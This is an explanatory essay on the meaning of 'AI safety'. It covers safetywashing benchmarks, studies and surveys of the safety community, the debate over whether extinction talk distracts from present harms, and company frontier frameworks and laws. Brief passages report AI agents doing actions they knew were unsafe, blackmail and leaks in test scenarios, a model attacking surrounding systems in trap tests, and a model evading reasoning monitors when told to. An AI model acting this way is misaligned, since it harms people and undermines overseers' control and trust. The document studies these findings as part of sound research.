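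Calibration gives the clearest explanation of how the confusion can arise. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. For answers that a model gives with confidence c and gets right with frequency a, one can split the score into two parts:

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration error with a second part that depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, even though neither has any calibration error. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues want researchers to build more benchmarks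 like the latter, which leave capability out by design.

The study gives three reasons why safetywashing happens, but does not test them. Work by a famous safety researcher gets labelled as safety research by association, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe ordinary research as safety to please grantmakers. A high correlation shows that somebody could use a benchmark to mislead, but not that anyone has done so or meant to.

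### Objections to the test

Besides criticising benchmarks, Ren and colleagues proposed restricting "AI safety" in machine learning to research goals that can be separated by measurement from general improvements in capability. This conflicts with how people use the word "safety" in most other fields. Better brakes, for example, improve both a car's safety and its performance. Similarly, patients are safer if a medical program misses fewer tumours because its makers trained a more capable model.

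The proposal makes more sense as advice about where to spend effort than as a definition. If larger models will be more truthful anyway, a safety researcher can leave truthfulness to the people building them. Ren and colleagues also accept that capability can make models more dangerous, and do not claim that every property related to safety is separate from capability. But as a definition, the proposal would make the meaning of "AI safety" change over time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary of the study, reports that TruthfulQA was less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, may change in the same way. Research on sycophancy could then stop counting as safety research even if the work itself stayed the same.

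The test also combines two separate questions, whether a benchmark measures anything that a capability score does not and whether a company could raise its score just by training a larger model. The WMDP biology benchmark has a correlation of −87.5% with capability, so it adds little to the capability score, and one can nearly predict the order of the models by reversing their capability ranking. But Ren and colleagues are right that it is hard to abuse, since larger models do worse on it and a company therefore cannot use it for safetywashing in the usual way.

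Ren and colleagues are less convincing on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. They took two question sets used in oversight experiments, QuALITY and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and found that more capable models answer more of the questions correctly. However, oversight experiments use these questions to test whether a less knowledgeable judge can get correct answers from a more knowledgeable system. A model's own score does not show whether the judge succeeds or whether a new method of supervision helps. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations do not isolate the judge's ability either. That is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but it does not show that the research is only about capability.

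A correlation between models also cannot show what caused a score. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. If so, capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The small sample also makes the correlations uncertain. With 26 models, treated as independent, Discrim-Eval's measured correlation of 33.2% is compatible with a true value between about −6% and 64%, so Ren and colleagues could not be sure that the true value is below their 40% line. MT-Bench is more clearly above the line, with a range of roughly 57% to 90%.

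A reader of "The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research" raised the more practical point that a benchmark's scores could correlate perfectly with capability yet hardly move, say from 50.1 to 50.4, a gain no company would boast about. The reader suggested reporting how much scores vary between models alongside the correlation. Ren and colleagues considered how steeply scores rise with capability, but based their main results on the correlation.

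### Later tests

The 2024 study's percentages describe models that are now far behind the frontier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest later tests, though it used different benchmarks. It covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and focused on agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions. The researchers measured capability with two tests of knowledge and compared it with the models' behaviour. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at a set of retail customer-service tasks (1 is a perfect match), but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with refraining from blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. After the researchers added newer models, the last two figures became 0.34 and −0.16. On this evidence, greater capability does not reliably make models' behaviour safer or less safe.

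Wang and colleagues also found that a benchmark can look like a test of capability or not, depending on how one adds up the answers. R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. If researchers average a model's success on the safe records and on the unsafe ones, the correlation with general knowledge is 0.71. If they count only the safe records, it is 0.16. R-Judge's official score, called F1, has a stranger fault. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and its warnings are correct as often as unsafe records occur, which is 52.7% of the time. Its score is therefore

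F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, although the program has not read a single record.

Their own early results show the danger of small samples. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

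*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found that agents in several studies recognised that an action was unsafe and did it anyway. This fits the 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that knowledge of ethics rose with capability, while good behaviour in the adventure games did not. A company that reports a high score on moral knowledge has therefore shown little about what its agents will do. Several of the surveyed benchmarks also gave preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own initiative.

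Comparing many models at once makes it hard to separate safety from everything else that differs between them. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests instead changing one model by giving it a different "personality". If its score on a safety benchmark changes while its score on a knowledge test stays the same, the benchmark is probably measuring something besides competence. Using one model avoids the problem of newer models having had more safety training, though a benchmark could pass this check and still measure something unrelated to harm.

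A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. The best score among 18 models, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was among the worst at difficult science questions. The score does not show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that it can be right to judge a capable model more harshly for what it makes possible. By that standard, the least capable model would be the safest. GPT-5, for example, might count as less safe than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

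## Interviews, surveys and experiments: how people understand the term

Some researchers have studied people directly, because counting papers cannot show what their authors mean by "AI safety" or where they learned that meaning. They have looked at how newcomers join the field, questioned experts and run experiments on the public.

### How newcomers learn the narrow meaning

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, published an article in the journal First Monday with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They argued that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", which shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The article belonged to a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the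 people who introduced the special issue believed the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications.

The team began in 2022 by looking at who was getting money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They then examined four "sites" where the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

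The article opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about doing the most good, and takes a job building language models to reduce the risk from them. Nobody has to tell the student that AI safety means preventing extinction, because the reading list and job adverts already use the term that way.

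The careers website 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, lists jobs that it says could help prevent an existential catastrophe. It ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Its early case for AI safety was that many people worked on ethics and almost nobody worked on extinction, so newcomers learned to see ethics as a separate subject. Forecasters ask when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause human extinction, and anyone who answers has accepted that extinction is worth estimating. Researchers post papers on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work, which keeps their vocabulary consistent. Entrants in prize competitions answer the sponsor's question in the sponsor's terms.

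The study started from a list of grants made by a fund committed to effective altruism, which probably influenced its result. Such a list leads mostly to people with ties to effective altruism, and would miss an engineer who tests the brakes of self-driving cars. The study is therefore better evidence of how one group came to share a meaning of the phrase than of how many people who use the phrase belong to that group. Ahmed does not claim that the subject belongs to the group, and has said that people were working on problems such as bias in hiring software for years before a community called itself "AI safety".

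Not everyone she interviewed held the beliefs that the article describes as foundational. She found most of them earnest, but some were not effective altruists or longtermists. Some people she met wore clothing with the movement's logo but told her that they just liked the community and did not identify with the movement. People can evidently pick up the vocabulary from friends and colleagues without accepting the philosophy behind it.

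### Insiders on their own insularity

Someone posted the article's abstract and introduction on a forum the community uses. None of the three comments addressed the argument, and one reader complained that the text was hard to read and had no clear main point. But other members of the community had been making criticisms similar to the article's.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes the community had made, the experts named insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, fringe views, neglect of policy, and contributing to the race between companies. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, a forum post about the interviews, thought the list came from two camps complaining about each other. One wanted the field to be less theoretical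 and less extreme, and the other wanted it to be more independent of the companies. This is some evidence against a single epistemic community, at least on strategy. But the interviewer took agreement on the meaning of the term for granted. One question asked which research direction "will reduce existential risk the most", which assumes that AI safety experts work on reducing existential risk.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the problem at greater length. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field. According to the article, many alignment researchers gather on the forum LessWrong, and some publish their findings mainly, or at least first, there. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger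 asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

These habits have a reasonable defence. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then the model it describes may be out of date. For years most academics also considered the subject fringe, so its researchers had little choice but to build their own institutions. But mistakes can last longer when reviewers and authors share assumptions. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists.

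In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample was small, so the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Navaie defines AI safety broadly, as preventing harm throughout a system's life, and treats alignment as one part of it, so a researcher can write about alignment without using the narrow meaning of AI safety.

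The forum post *What just happened?* says that "alignment research", let alone "AI safety", no longer has a widespread definition under which it is reliably good for the world. It traces part of the change to the more practical approach that spread around the time OpenAI was founded, with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an early step.

### Who knows the vocabulary

If a community passes on its meaning through its own venues, AI researchers elsewhere may not know its vocabulary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

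| Idea | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

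Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it fairly well or well. The idea is therefore less obscure than the abstract suggests.

People who knew these terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. The relationship is also often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most respondents barely knew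 the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

The survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because each text took less than five minutes to read.

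The comparison between professions is based on very few people. Field reports 66.3% academics, 16.3% in industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so about 25 respondents seem not to have stated their profession. Field's averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 13/7 ≈ 1.86, so they probably describe seven people. Many of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

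Field introduces AI safety broadly, as the study of risks posed by AI systems, but all four terms come from work on controlling or aligning very capable AI. An engineer who has spent twenty years writing safety cases for aircraft software could score zero, and so could someone who audits hiring models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would recognise this pattern of stating a broad definition but using a narrow one.

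### What researchers in both camps consider grave

The August 2026 study *Studying People to Study AI* gave safety and ethics researchers the same questionnaire. It recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts both groups. Of the 93 respondents, 32 named technical research as their main field, 26 sociotechnical research, 25 governance and 10 "normative" work such as philosophy. Seventy-seven identified with more than one field.

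Respondents rated four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction. They considered biased decisions and extinction more serious than the other two. Technical researchers did not differ significantly from the rest on this. They may place bias and extinction in different fields, but they did not seem to think that one mattered much less than the other. However, people who attend a conference on safe *and* ethical AI are more likely than most to take both seriously.

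The study was mainly about research with human participants, such as interviews, trials and fieldwork. All the groups thought they would benefit from doing more of it than they do now. They disagreed about how useful it is compared with automated tests and other technical methods. On a five-point scale, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful for grave risks that already exist. The figure fell by 0.33 for future risks, and by 0.32 if the respondent was a technical researcher. For a technical researcher thinking about extinction, the advantage almost disappears:

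0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09

For the same researcher thinking about biased decisions, the figure is 0.42 (0.74 − 0.32). Technical researchers therefore still saw value in studying people, especially for present harms.

Time was the greatest obstacle to human studies, followed by money. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had dropped a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Others described pressure from colleagues. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared people would think she was "just here because I'm a woman". The choice of method can influence which harms seem to belong to AI safety. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of pathogens without involving the public, but they can't learn whether people become dependent on a chatbot without studying its users. The paper also warns against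 "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a badly designed study to make it look well founded.

The people most sceptical of human studies were probably less likely to volunteer for the 17 interviews, and only seven survey respondents worked in industry. The questionnaire asked about "Safe & Ethical AI", which let people take part without choosing a side, but it did not ask what "AI safety" means.

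A larger study suggests that experts' worries do not divide neatly into safety and ethics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, from a list of 24. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%. The five-year horizon may have discouraged experts from choosing dangers they expect later.

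### The argument that extinction distracts

Many critics of the narrow meaning say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial made this argument, which predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 paper that draws on interviews, one scholar pointed out that books by Bostrom and Tegmark contain wonderful stories, which make their subject easy to talk about but don't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

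Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give a fuller version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They describe a longtermist calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly endless number of future people, outweighs any harm confined to the present. The result looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it leaves out dignity and rights, which are hard to express as numbers. Loi and colleagues add that companies can easily accept this ranking, because research on a hypothetical superintelligence does not threaten their current business. They also say the calculation ignores slower routes to disaster, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat.

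They argue that money and access have followed the ranking. One of their examples is a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a technology adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows one way a funder could influence policy, but it doesn't show that Heinrich neglected any present harm as a result.

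*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics blame such talk for effects such as hype, investment and the prominence of technology executives. For each effect, they need to show that it happened, that extinction talk caused it, and that it took attention from present harms. The causal claim often fails. Investment did rise, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people speak only of abstract future systems and openly play down present harm.

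The first step is easy to establish for political attention. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the question of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by 2023. It is harder to establish whether these institutions would otherwise have spent the time on bias or on something unrelated to AI.

### Testing the argument on the public

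*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment assigned participants to one of four groups. The first group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how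 great their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The results for those ratings were:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
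| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised the p-values to account for the number of tests they ran. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. By that standard, the only clear change is in the first row, where reading about extinction made people slightly *more* inclined to think AI is capable of immediate harm.

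Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on that experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. However, people rated one statement of each kind in the second experiment and all the statements in the third, and rating them all may have reminded people of harms they would otherwise have overlooked.

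People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, whatever they had read. We would expect very different ratings if the public had a fixed amount of worry and extinction had used up most of it.

Still, the experiments cannot fully support the article's title. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. A rating scale also lets someone give both extinction and biased hiring nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one AI bill or a foundation with money for one grant has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI as human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals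 but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

Evidence about institutions would have to come from their decisions. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers provides a hint about academic research. Ethics research did not shrink overall as safety research grew, although it might have grown more without the competition. For governments, one could compare how much time parliamentary committees spent on discrimination by AI before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. If that time fell only in countries where the statement received heavy coverage, the result would support the critics much better than any questionnaire.

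### What opinion polls ask

Polls on AI mostly measure feelings and preferences. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, reviews polls of the American public. These covered awareness and use of AI, trust, support for particular applications, opinions of AI laboratories, regulation, expected milestones and concern about risks. Concern consistently outweighed excitement, although many people said they felt both equally when that was an option.

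Those subjects do not include the meaning of "AI safety". A warehouse worker who fears losing a job and a student who fears human extinction can both tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI. If then asked whether the government should do more for AI safety, both may say yes while imagining different laws. A campaigner could then cite the total as support for either law.

Pollsters could describe several projects in plain words, such as a hiring audit, a pathogen study and a test of a self-driving car's brakes, and ask which count as AI safety. They could use the term "AI safety" with half the respondents and "AI security" or "AI ethics" with the other half, to see how much the label changes the answers. If most people included the hiring audit, researchers who treat bias as a separate subject would be using the term differently from the public whose support they want.

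## What company policies, laws and government bodies count as AI safety

People who write rules about AI safety can't easily leave the term undefined, because someone will later have to decide whether a particular model or accident falls under the rules. AI companies wrote the first detailed rules of this kind in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says these company policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Much of what the law now treats as AI safety therefore began as dangers that companies had listed in their own policies.

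### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework names a dangerous ability, the level at which it becomes worrying, and the safeguards a company must have ready when a test shows that a model has reached that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. For biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The year matters because today's search engines contain AI. The pathogen study is one way to test whether a model gives novices this much help.

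If the chatbot group gets much further, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or run the whole production process without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

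In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra met this definition.

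OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

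OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had by then trained the model to refuse 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with attacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also tested both models with traps based on the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers, added monitors that can stop an agent partway through a task, and released Astra two days later.

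The framework evidently delayed a release, but it left much to OpenAI's judgement. The 2025 text required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. It then announced on the same day that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed its rule, because the company decided both when the rule applied and when it had done enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already changing the framework.

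Anthropic has moved further from fixed promises. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

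### Which dangers have a threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers in twelve companies' frameworks. Eleven mention chemical or biological weapons, and eleven mention cyberattacks if Cohere's reference to malware counts. Only xAI and the South Korean company Naver use the phrase "loss of control", though eight frameworks cover something like it if one includes AI that copies itself, acts with great autonomy or automates AI research.

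Companies that name the same danger may set different thresholds for it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared three companies' cyber thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that Anthropic had none. METR had listed cyber operations among the dangers in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, but that version left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber operations but has not promised any particular response.

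OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each kind of attack as

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm is $240 million, so the model adds $140 million. An equally skilled model might add almost nothing if only a few trusted testers could use it. It could then cross OpenAI's line without crossing DeepMind's.

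Our hiring model would cross neither. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, a way to measure the ability behind it, and a severe result, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way or on that scale with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A biased hiring model might meet the first two conditions, but its harm is not that severe, employers discriminated long before AI, and a court can order compensation. OpenAI says that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere and made the conditions strict so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

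The dangers that companies track also vary. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its products and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind's framework lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot that was extremely good at changing how people vote could therefore trigger Google DeepMind's framework but not OpenAI's.

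The chipmaker NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, are the two companies whose frameworks cover discrimination. NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale" among the possible risks of frontier models, and *Whose Safety?* reports that this risk triggers mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere covers harm from ordinary use, including illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. It may do so because customers such as banks and employers can end up in court if they use a biased model.

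METR found no capability thresholds in either framework. This makes some sense for discrimination, because bias is a pattern in a system's results and a weak model can be as biased as a strong one. But a company could easily set a numerical trigger based on those results. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long suspected discrimination in hiring when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a company adopted this rule and its model passed 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.7 and the company would have to investigate. Most companies leave discrimination out of their frameworks because they have chosen to concentrate on catastrophes, not because it can't be measured.

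### "Safety" in product rules

The same companies also use "safety" for rules about what a chatbot may say and to whom. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, begins with the Critical cyber rating and ends with age-appropriate limits for users under 18. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists "youth safety" and frontier model safety under "Safety", but deepfakes under "AI resilience". Anthropic leaves harms below the catastrophic level to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind describes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) as a complement to Google's other "responsibility and safety practices".

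A frontier framework governs whether a company may train or release a model, while most product rules govern particular conversations. If a chatbot helps a 15-year-old hide an eating disorder, the company may retrain it, add a filter or restrict the account. But thousands of such answers would not bring the model closer to a High rating, because the framework has no category for them. OpenAI reports that Astra applies its limits for minors more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but its overview includes no failure rate that would have stopped the launch.

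Whether Astra is safer than its predecessor therefore depends on the risk. According to the overview, it is more dangerous in the hands of a hacker, better at handling sensitive conversations, and harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI treats all of these as safety findings, though a parent and a network administrator would reasonably care about different ones.

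Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation together with malware, so Cohere treats child protection partly as a matter of frontier safety, while OpenAI covers it in its product rules.

### What the laws cover

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" by a number of victims or a sum of money. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later analysis gave it as more than 50. Neither the statute nor these passages of the analyses explain the choice of 50.

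New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and more than $100 million worth of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. A test of the developer's revenue replaced the cost test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The two states now also define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

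The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the Act still binds them. The code's chapter on "safety and security" applies only to models with systemic risk.

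The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no legal force, but ministers use it as a guide to the subject. It sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law.

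| | Models covered | Harm that counts | Named dangers | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
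| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of victims | The same four kinds of weapon, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
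| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI, with no threshold | No minimum | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | None |

The European computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Both are rough measures of how dangerous a model is. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing could fall entirely outside the American laws. California's legislators foresaw this and told the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

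SB 53 requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an older distinction in safety engineering between societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people, and individual risk, the chance that any one person will die in a given year. California's definition covers only societal risk. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, 52 people would die in a year, more than the law's threshold of 50, but no single incident would come near it. The deaths also wouldn't fit any of the dangers the law lists.

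Companies do not have to use the legal definition in their own policies. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims. An accident that injured 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well below the level of harm in either company's definition.

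SB 53 also leaves much of the definition to the companies it regulates. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. It must not make false statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI can therefore still rewrite its thresholds when a model approaches them, but it must disclose the change. The objection that people outside the companies should decide how much risk is acceptable still applies.

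### One accident under several rules

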